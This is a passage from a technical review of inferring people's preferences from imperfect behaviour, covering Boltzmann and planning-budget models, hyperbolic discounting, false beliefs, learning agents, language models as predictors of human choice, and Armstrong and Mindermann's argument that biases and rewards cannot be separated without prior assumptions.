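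Their first test used a maze with five exits, each with an unknown reward. Five simulated people searched to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The budget model predicted the exact next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone searched 20 steps deep. The budget model had an advantage because the simulated people followed its assumptions. It recovered their search depths almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of the exits' rewards, so someone's preferences can remain uncertain even when the model of how she plans is correct.

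The gains on real human behaviour were much smaller. In one data set, 948 pairs of people played a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is even more purple. The budget is the number of steps of this kind of reasoning. When the budget could vary with the players' skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When the budget varied with the difficulty of the round, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

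In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves. The best existing approach, which fits a different parameter of the search, predicted 43.8%, and a network that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.1%. As expected, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. Because everyone was trying to win, the chess test showed that the method can measure planning, but not that it can recover unknown preferences.

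### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also assumes that a person's errors are independent of each other. Suppose someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. She takes A four days in a row. If the observer knows that she only wants a short walk, the model still gives B the highest probability on the fifth day, whereas most people would expect her to take A again.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, which contains this example, suggest that a person makes a noisy choice among whole policies:

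P(policy) ∝ exp(α × expected total reward of the policy)

The person picks one policy and follows it throughout. She is more likely to pick a good policy, but if she picks a flawed one, she keeps making the same errors, and an observer can learn which errors to expect.

The change matters even more when the reward is unknown. Suppose a person has only routes A and B, is e times as likely to adopt the habit of taking the one she likes better, and follows her habit on nine days out of ten. After four days of A, the observer can be nearly certain that A is her habit, and gives a 90% probability that she will take A on the fifth day. But the four days are evidence of only one choice, the choice of habit, so the probability that she prefers A rises from 50% to only 73%. A hundred more days on route A would leave it at 73%. An observer who treated the four days as independent choices, each with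 odds of e to 1 in favour of the preferred route, would put that probability at 98%.

Laidlaw and Dragan predicted behaviour in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They assumed the reward was known, so they didn't test the inference of unknown rewards. The game has far too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. The training rewarded policies that scored well and differed from one another, and it used no human data. A second network learned to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

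In tests on recordings of real people in three kitchens, the Boltzmann model and a model trained to play optimally predicted no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a network trained on many human games, although it could learn about each player only from that player's game, which lasted under three minutes.

They then trained artificial partners to cook with a simulated person. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving the partner a memory of the person's past actions made little difference, though this may be because such partners are harder to train. The method still assumes that people are fairly close to optimal.

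### Thought as a cost

These models describe how much people plan, but they don't explain why they stop. *Resource rationality* treats a person's errors as the result of the best use of limited thought. She chooses an amount of thinking n to maximise

expected value of the action she picks after n steps of thought − cost of n steps of thought

In the fruit maze, suppose the peach lover thinks there is a 20% chance of a peach around the corner. Finding it would gain her 2, so looking further is worth 0.4 on average. If the mental effort subtracts 0.5, she does best to take the apple. If the peach were worth 10 to her, finding it would gain her 9, so looking further would be worth 1.8 and she would keep looking.

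On this view, how far ahead someone plans depends on what is at stake. This fits the chess results, where people seemed to search more when they had more time or a stronger opponent. Thinking is therefore also evidence about preferences, since a visitor who stops to study the maze probably cares which fruit she gets. But an observer can explain almost any error by assuming that thinking takes enough effort, so the theory makes firm predictions only if the observer can measure that effort separately.

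In an experiment called Mouselab, rewards are hidden at the points of a branching tree. The participant can click to reveal them one at a time, paying for each, and then chooses a path and collects the rewards on it. Her clicks show what she considered before she decided, and the payments represent the effort of thinking.

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, asked which trees reveal the most about a person's planning limits. In their version, each hidden reward is −4, −2, 2 or 4, and each click deducts 1. The simulated participant looks one, two or three steps ahead and remembers only the last few rewards she has revealed. The researchers scored each tree by its expected information gain, the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about these limits.

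In the fruit maze, for example, suppose the observer knows that the visitor prefers peaches, but thinks she is equally likely to look two steps ahead or to plan fully. The observer then has 1 bit of uncertainty about how she plans. Seeing her choice in the original maze removes about 0.3 bits of it on average. If the peach is only two steps away, both kinds of visitor behave identically, so seeing her choice removes none.

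Computing the gain exactly requires a new posterior for every simulated record in every tree. Dubey and colleagues trained a network to approximate these posteriors, and it ranked the trees in nearly the same order with much less computation. No single tree was best for every purpose.

An observer could use such a task, where the rewards are known, to measure someone's planning limits before inferring her preferences in another situation. This would work only if the limits carry over to the new situation, but Dubey and colleagues cite recent evidence that people's strategic reasoning varies with the situation.

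### Language models as human models

A language model can supply the prior and also predict the person's behaviour, without anyone writing a model of planning. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tried this with a robot that builds a structure of coloured pieces with a person. Each knows only what the finished structure should look like from their own side. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model lists moves she would plausibly make, then compares them with what she did. The robot finished in fewer steps with this inference than without it, but only five people took part, and the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions were.

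Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested how accurately language models from 2024 predict people's choices. They used 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, for which many people's choices were on record. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices.

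When GPT-4o did not reason step by step, its predictions were less rational but no more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo's responses suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities completely. Oddly, GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

They also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People tend to interpret each other's choices as if the chooser were rational, even though they often choose irrationally. An inference can therefore match human judgment, as SIPS's did, and still be wrong about what someone wants.

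Researchers have mostly tested newer models by having them make choices themselves rather than predict other people's. This made little difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o's own choices were about as rational as its predictions of other people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the models it tested as consistent and rational, but not replicas of human decision-making. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and a group of people, and found that models trained to reason chose much like an ideal rational agent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default.

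Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often answered questions about beliefs rationally. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was described as a treat instead of a routine replacement, as people do.

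But a theory of human choice also predicts that someone buying a treat will care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the behaviour more human-like. A model can therefore predict which way people's choices will shift and still be wrong about the trade-off behind them, which an observer needs to know.

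*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) suggests a reason for the mismatch. It distinguishes a "solver", which looks for the best answer, from a "sampler", which produces the range of things people might do, including their mistakes. It cites evidence that the later stages of training can make a model's answers less like the range of human responses, and that extra reasoning doesn't fix this.

So current reasoning models probably still overestimate how rational people are, at least with gambles, although tests of the models' own choices can't settle this. Training on records of human choices helps. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained this way on the same gambles predicted people's choices about as well as specialised models. Without such training, a language model applied to the fruit maze might predict that anyone who wanted the peach would find it, and infer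 that the visitor who turned left prefers apples.

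## People who are uncertain, mistaken or inconsistent over time

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to infer people's preferences together with their false beliefs and lapses of self-control. They give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't. The visitor to the fruit maze missed the peach because she stopped planning too soon, but the smoker may have thought about her smoking for years. An observer who counts her cigarettes can predict the next one very well and still be wrong about what she values.

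### Plans that people make and then abandon

In the basic model, each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ. Someone who prefers the larger and later of two rewards a month in advance will therefore still prefer it on the day. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which many behavioural scientists think describes people better, multiplies a reward at delay d by

1/(1 + kd)

where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k = 1 per day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so she takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth only 3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

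Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has joined, the effort of exercising is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would now prefer to go home.

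Her behaviour depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* planner assumes she will stick to her plan, so she joins and then never exercises. A *sophisticated* planner knows she would give up, so she doesn't join. A *resolute* planner joins and exercises, because she keeps to the preferences she started with. All three have the same reward function and k. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting would probably conclude that the sophisticated planner doesn't care about exercise.

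Modelling the bias correctly doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate proved that unlimited observations of a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour are not, in general, enough to work out what she would do if she discounted consistently.

### Temptation on the way to a café

Evans and his colleagues used a small town laid out on a grid, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This looks like a mistake whatever she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

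Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to each of them, the café is worth 25, and k = 1 per step:

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value from the start | Value at the second doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 2.0 | |
| Doughnut shop on the short route | 6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Café by the short route | 8 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Café by the detour | 10 | 2.3 | |

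Alice is naive. She leaves for the café because its value of 2.8 is the highest of her options, but at the doughnut shop's door the doughnut is worth more to her than the café. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go to the nearer doughnut shop. She would take the short route to the café only if the café were worth more than 30 to her, because then she could walk past the door.

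In the formal model, the agent chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, with expected utility

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. When she actually acts, d is 0. The two planners differ only in how they predict a′. The naive planner assumes her future self will choose as if the delay were d + 1, which is how the options look to her today. The sophisticated planner knows that her future self will choose with the delay back at 0.

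The agent may also be unsure about the state of the world, such as whether the noodle shop is open. She starts with a belief about this and revises it by Bayes' rule as she observes more.

An observer then has five unknowns: the utilities, the initial beliefs, the type of planner (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), k and α. Evans and colleagues gave each an independent uniform prior over a bounded range and inferred all five together.

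The model infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, and with the numbers in the table its value must be between 18 and 30. Below 18 she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 30 she would have resisted the doughnuts.

Beth's walk has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed. Her detour also leads towards the shop, so she may have wanted noodles, found it shut and settled for the café. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but it provides no evidence about this preference if she knew the shop was closed. The observer therefore can't infer the preference without also inferring her beliefs.

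In one example, someone chose the doughnut chain in two episodes and the café in one. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. She reached the café by the route that avoids temptation, which suggests that her doughnut shop visits were lapses. The 59% rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour.

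### What human judges thought

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town, and they saw two earlier episodes that suggested she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. Explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks received lower ratings.

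In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. The three leading types of explanation were the same for people and the model, but both now ranked temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one doughnut branch more than the other. Temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, so without other evidence it is less likely.

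In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two visits to the doughnut chain, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. This split of 27 to 23 is weak evidence that people lean towards the café, but better evidence that many of them don't simply count visits.

These experiments can show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but they can't show that either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were lines on a map and had no preferences to infer. People and the model may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues relied on people being good at interpreting simple, familiar situations, and listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

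The model also assumes that Alice's undiscounted utilities represent what she really wants. Under this assumption, her preference at the doughnut shop's door is a lapse, and her preference at the start of the walk is closer to what she really wants. Most people would probably agree with this view of the smoker who wants to quit, but it is less obviously right for someone who plans a healthy lunch every day and enjoys a doughnut instead.

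### Nine days to write an essay

An observer who leaves out discounting can badly misjudge what a procrastinator cares about. A student has nine days to write an essay. The effort of writing it has a utility of −1 on the day she does it. The mark arrives nine days after the deadline and has a utility of 20 if she cares about the course and 0 if she doesn't. In this example, α = 4 and the observer starts out thinking she is as likely to care as not.

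Without discounting, a student who cares gains 19 whichever day she writes, so she loses nothing by waiting another day. The Boltzmann model gives her a 50% chance of waiting on each of the first eight days, compared with 98% for a student who doesn't care. Each of those days that a student waits nearly doubles the odds that she doesn't care.

Now suppose she cares but is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1. On the first day, she values the effort at −1 if she writes the essay immediately, but at only −1/9 if she waits until the last day. The mark is worth 20/18, or 1.1, either way. So she plans to write on the last day, and waits with a probability of 97% on the first day and 88% on the eighth. On the ninth and last day, the mark is worth 20/10 = 2, which outweighs the effort, and she writes the essay with a probability of 98%.

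The table compares an observer who rules out discounting with one who gives this kind of discounting a 50% chance:

| What the observer has seen | Probability that she cares, no discounting | Probability that she cares, discounting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Six days of waiting | 2% | 31% |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.4% | 28% |
| Eight days of waiting, then the essay | 20% | 95% |

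The first observer becomes almost certain that she doesn't care. Even after she hands in the essay, this observer thinks she probably wrote it by accident. An assistant with these beliefs might stop reminding her about deadlines, even though she needs the reminders.

The second observer does better partly by staying uncertain. Both an indifferent student and a procrastinator would wait, so eight days of waiting can't show which one the student is. Writing the essay on the last day is much stronger evidence, because an indifferent student would hardly ever do it. If the observer had stopped watching on the eighth day, it would have given the wrong answer a 72% probability, even with a correct model of procrastination.

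### People who don't have all the facts

The noodle shop shows why an observer has to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for this, where g is the person's goal, b her belief and s the true state:

P(g, beliefs | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × ∏ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The sum is over every possible true state. Each action depends on the person's goal and on what she believed just before acting, not on the true state.

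Suppose a noodle shop is closed, and the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a walker likes noodles best and, independently, a 50% chance that she thinks the shop is open. If both are true, she walks there 88% of the time; otherwise, she does so 12% of the time. Seeing her walk there raises both probabilities to 81%. An observer who assumes she knows the shop is closed would treat her walk as a random error and learn nothing about whether she likes noodles best.

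If a person is heading to a shop that she doesn't know is closed, an assistant that wants to help her should tell her it is closed rather than guide her there. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), distinguishes a person's actual preferences from her informed preferences, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts.

When someone acts repeatedly under uncertainty, her problem is a POMDP. One approach (Choi and Kim, 2011) treats each possible belief as a state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, so the observer can apply standard IRL. This is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. A commuter who wonders only whether the bus is late needs one probability to describe her belief, but a walker who doesn't know which of ten shops are open needs a probability for each of 1,024 possible situations.

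### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

A person's uncertainty can make their preferences easier to infer. Suppose the commuter always takes the option with the highest expected value. The observer knows that the bus is worth 2 to her when it is on time and −3 when it is late, and wants to infer how much a bicycle ride is worth to her. On mornings when she can see whether the bus is on time, she takes it if it is and cycles if it isn't. The observer learns only that the ride is worth between −3 and 2, however many of these mornings they watch.

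On foggy mornings, she has to judge from the queue how likely the bus is to be late. If she cycles whenever the chance is above 20%, the observer can work out that cycling is worth 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 to her. The fog adds cases between the two clear ones, and the point where she switches shows how she weighs the outcomes.

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell proved a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating a healthy patient and 1 − c for failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats at 10% or more therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

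To find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every diagnosis is certain, p = 0 and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor.

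The observer can learn from an imperfect decision-maker, such as a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them well. If the observer knows which information she uses, it needs roughly the same number of decisions as for a perfect decision-maker. If it must also infer which information she uses, the number grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the result needs an extra condition on how the possible decision rules relate to each other.

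Hard cases matter less with a Boltzmann chooser, whose mistakes already show how close two options are.

The main weakness is that the observer has to know how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack, and assume that the doctor knows it too. Suppose a doctor overestimates every low risk by a factor of two. She means to treat patients whose risk is at least 10%, but treats those whose risk is at least 5%. The observer would infer that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she thinks it is 9 times as bad.

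### Mistaken ideas about how things work

A doctor can be wrong about a patient's condition. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who brakes too hard on ice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that such people act almost optimally according to their own model of the world, which may differ from reality.

Reddy and colleagues first observe someone doing tasks whose rewards are already known, and look for the internal model that makes her actions most probable. They then use that model, in place of the true transition probabilities, to infer her reward in a new task. One known task is usually not enough, because if someone has only tried to reach one target, an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything she does. They therefore used several tasks, and in some tests also restricted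 the internal model to outcomes that are possible in reality.

One experiment tested reward inference on a simulated person in a grid world. Standard maximum entropy IRL failed to recover her reward because it assumed she knew how the world worked. It succeeded when it used a learned internal model, meaning a model of how she thought the world worked. Learning the reward and the internal model at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first.

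They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the internal model that best fit their actions was a slower version of the game. An assistant used this model to work out where the player was trying to go next, then chose the action that would get there in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

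This shows that the slower model was useful for helping people, but not that players believed the game was slow, since slow reactions could produce similar play. The assistant inferred only the player's next intended position, so the study with people did not test whether the method can recover an unknown reward.

### When the observer is wrong about the situation

An observer can also misjudge the situation in which a person made her choice. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) worked out how much harm this can do. In their setting, a person says which of two recorded episodes is better, but the reward depends on a state that the observer can't see. Their motivating case is a chatbot that has access to what a user types but not to what the user believes or intends.

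The observer keeps a belief about the hidden state and updates it after each observation, using an imperfect model learned from data. Every update adds a new error, and some of the old error carries over. If m is an upper limit on the average share that carries over, and m is below 1, then

expected belief error after t steps ≤ (1 − mᵗ)/(1 − m) × error added per step

With m = 0.5, the belief error never exceeds twice the error added in one step, however long the episode. With m = 0.9, it can reach ten times that error. If the hidden state hardly ever changes, the condition on m fails and the bound doesn't apply.

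The belief errors then distort the comparison data from which the observer estimates the reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the error in the reward has the form

√(number of features / number of comparisons) + √(belief error)

Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term of the bound. Halving the second term requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. A chatbot company that misunderstands its users' situations therefore can't be sure that asking them for more ratings will correct this. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

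Zolnouri and Cayci assume the person's answers reflect a correct belief about the hidden state. If both she and the observer are mistaken, as a patient and a doctor might be about a treatment, the paper's bound doesn't cover the part of the error that comes from her mistake.

### People who are still learning what they like

A new subscriber to a film service may watch a comedy, a documentary and a thriller before she finds that she likes thrillers. Her first choices reflect curiosity more than taste, and her policy changes as she learns, so Ramachandran and Amir's formula describes her choices poorly.

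Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than someone with experience. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices can't show which fruit she likes. A newcomer presses the left button, gets an apple, and assumes that the button gives apples. If she values a fruit she likes at 1, a fruit she dislikes at −1, and the untried button at 0, then with α = 1 she presses the left button again 73% of the time if she likes apples and 27% of the time if she doesn't. Her second press is informative because she is reacting to the fruit she got from the first.

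The observer has to know that the person is learning. Giles and Chan simulated learners in a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each starting at a probability of 4%. When the observer assumed that the learner had a fixed policy, the true reward function's probability was barely above 4% after 181 recorded attempts. Treating someone with a fixed policy as a learner was about as harmful. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less, as long as the observer allowed for some kind of learning. These were all simulations, but they support letting people practise a task before recording them, as is commonly done.

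In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can reliably infer without knowing the learning rule. They first considered a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. They proved that an observer can identify good actions for such a learner but can't be sure of learning anything else about her preferences.

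An observer can predict that whatever the learner did last time is best. Over the whole record, this prediction loses at most slightly more than the learner herself does. However, the observer cannot always recover her reward function, because the same behaviour can be optimal under different reward functions. Suppose a subscriber watches a thriller every night from the start. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she likes, or if she likes all films equally. These two reward functions are a fixed distance apart, so any estimate must be far from at least one of them, however long the record.

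The result is better if her choices gradually settle into the Boltzmann pattern for her true rewards. The observer can then count how often she picks each option and convert the frequencies into rewards with the Boltzmann choice formula, which requires knowing α. Her early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades. If her own estimates improve at a typical rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of choices, so a hundred times as many choices make it about ten times smaller. The error is larger when she rarely picks some options.

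This is consistent with the finding that learners can be especially informative. Giles and Chan's observer knew roughly how the person learned and could interpret each change in her behaviour. The impossibility proof covers every no-regret learner, including one who never tries a second option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that their Boltzmann learner is an unrealistic model of limited human reasoning, because she eventually has to estimate every option's value perfectly. A real subscriber may enjoy three thrillers and never find out that she would have liked the documentaries more.

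## Whether biases and preferences can be learned together

An observer could infer both Alice's weak self-control and her taste in food only because it started with a short list of ways she might plan. People also have biases that nobody has listed, so it would be useful to learn how someone plans from the same behaviour that shows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this is impossible without assumptions that observation cannot supply.

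They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, their term for the human model. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. If her policy is π, then

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. It already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so it can predict her perfectly. It only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy. Their argument that it can't do this has five steps:

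| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| Whatever an assistant does, it may lose at least half as much as the worst possible assistant | Proved |
| Some absurd explanations of behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be | Proved, if the programming language is "reasonable" |
| A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple | Proved, on the same condition |
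| The sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones | Argued, not proved |

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The proof of the first step combines any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. For example, if a person smokes every day, at least three explanations fit everything she does. She may value smoking and plan well, she may value her health and be addicted, or she may want only to collect stamps and be so confused about how to get them that she smokes instead.

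Bayes' rule doesn't help, because the likelihood now depends on the planner too:

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, p) × P(p), over all planners p

The last factor is the observer's prior over planners. Without one, the likelihood is undefined, so the behaviour isn't evidence for one reward function over another. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is can't imply what ought to be.

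The second step measures the harm this could do, using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for an equivalent problem. Suppose an assistant can buy the smoker cigarettes, hide the ones she has, or do nothing. If she values smoking, these actions are worth 1, −1 and 0 to her. If she wants to stop, they are worth −1, 1 and 0. An assistant that buys or hides cigarettes loses 2 compared with the best choice if it has misjudged her. Doing nothing loses 1 in either case, half the worst loss, and choosing at random among the three can't guarantee a smaller loss.

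The general proof works the same way. It uses the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, together with the negative of that function. Whatever the assistant does, its losses under these two reward functions add up to the gap, so at least one loss is half the gap or more. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and an observer with good reason to exclude some of them may be able to do better.

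### Why more observations don't settle it

Watching the same person in several environments can remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping if the observer knows how she plans, but it may not help if the observer doesn't.

Suppose the observer learns that the smoker would keep smoking if cigarettes cost twice as much, if all her friends quit, and even if a doctor offered her a treatment that always works. She might make these choices because she values smoking, or because she is in denial about the health risks or convinced that she would soon start again. If these explanations predict the same choice in every situation, real or hypothetical, observing her choices cannot change the odds between them. An assistant that assumes her choices reflect her preferences might then offer her cigarettes at random moments, which she may not want at all.

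Scientists often face theories that make identical predictions, and this usually does no harm. Armstrong's later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, so an engineer could use either. With preferences, the choice matters because an assistant would act differently depending on which explanation of a person's behaviour it adopted. A comment on the post points out that someone who avoids heroin now would behave as if she wanted it once she had tried it. An assistant could therefore classify her current avoidance as the mistake.

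The same ambiguity affects judgments about manipulation. Suppose someone sees a manipulative advert and buys the product. She wanted the product if she plans rationally regardless of what she has just seen, but not if the advert overrode her judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system which assumes she plans rationally will conclude that its adverts show people things they really like.

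Some people think the smoker example rests on a confusion. On their view, the smoker does prefer to smoke, as her behaviour shows. Her belief that she prefers not to, or her wish that she did, is part of her opinion of herself, and the example is puzzling only if we expect her preferences to match that opinion.

Defining preferences as whatever people act on is coherent, but it doesn't tell an assistant whether to serve the preference a smoker acts on or the one she endorses, and her behaviour doesn't show which it should serve. The definition also assumes that the planner never makes mistakes, which implies that a chess player who blunders away her queen wanted to lose it. Most people would reject that conclusion about chess, so they need some other reason to accept the same reasoning about smoking.

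### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

Scientists would normally reject the angels because the theory is needlessly complicated. An observer of people could likewise give simpler pairs of planner and reward a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). In the usual version of this prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less probable.

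The trouble is that three absurd pairs are very simple once the observer knows the policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She has never made a mistake |
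| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

The proof that these three absurd pairs are simple starts from the shortest program for any pair that fits her behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces her policy, so a program for the policy needs only a little more code. Each absurd pair needs only a little more code than the policy, so its shortest program is at most some constant c longer than the one the proof started from.

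The sensible pair also has an exact opposite, with a planner that reverses every reward before planning and a reward function that is the negative of hers:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A fairly competent person who wants to be healthy behaves identically to an equally competent person who wants to be ill and consistently works against her own wishes. A program that models the first person can be turned into a model of the second by adding two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she acts on it.

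This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is a single zero and all other pairs need very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions above add at most c bits, for some intuitively small c. Defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

The size of c matters a lot. If the two minus signs take ten bits, the sensible pair starts out 1,024 times as probable as its opposite, which would be good enough for many purposes. So the fourth step is weaker than it sounds, and the argument relies heavily on the fifth, which would make the sensible pair far less probable than the absurd ones. In a published report on the draft, a reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, made a similar complaint and asked for an upper limit on the constant it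 used.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer three reasons to believe the fifth step:

- A sensible pair has to specify how large a person's mistakes are in every situation. In 2004, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described how the last digits of people's social security numbers could affect what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person.
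- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways in a 1984 study. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle involving gambles, they gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple theory of rationality for a very long time without agreeing on one.

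None of this proves that the sensible pair is more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour. If her brain does something like setting goals and then planning imperfectly, the shortest program may work by running the sensible pair. The absurd pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. Few people think simplicity is useless in physics, even though absurd explanations are possible there too, such as an empty universe with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen.

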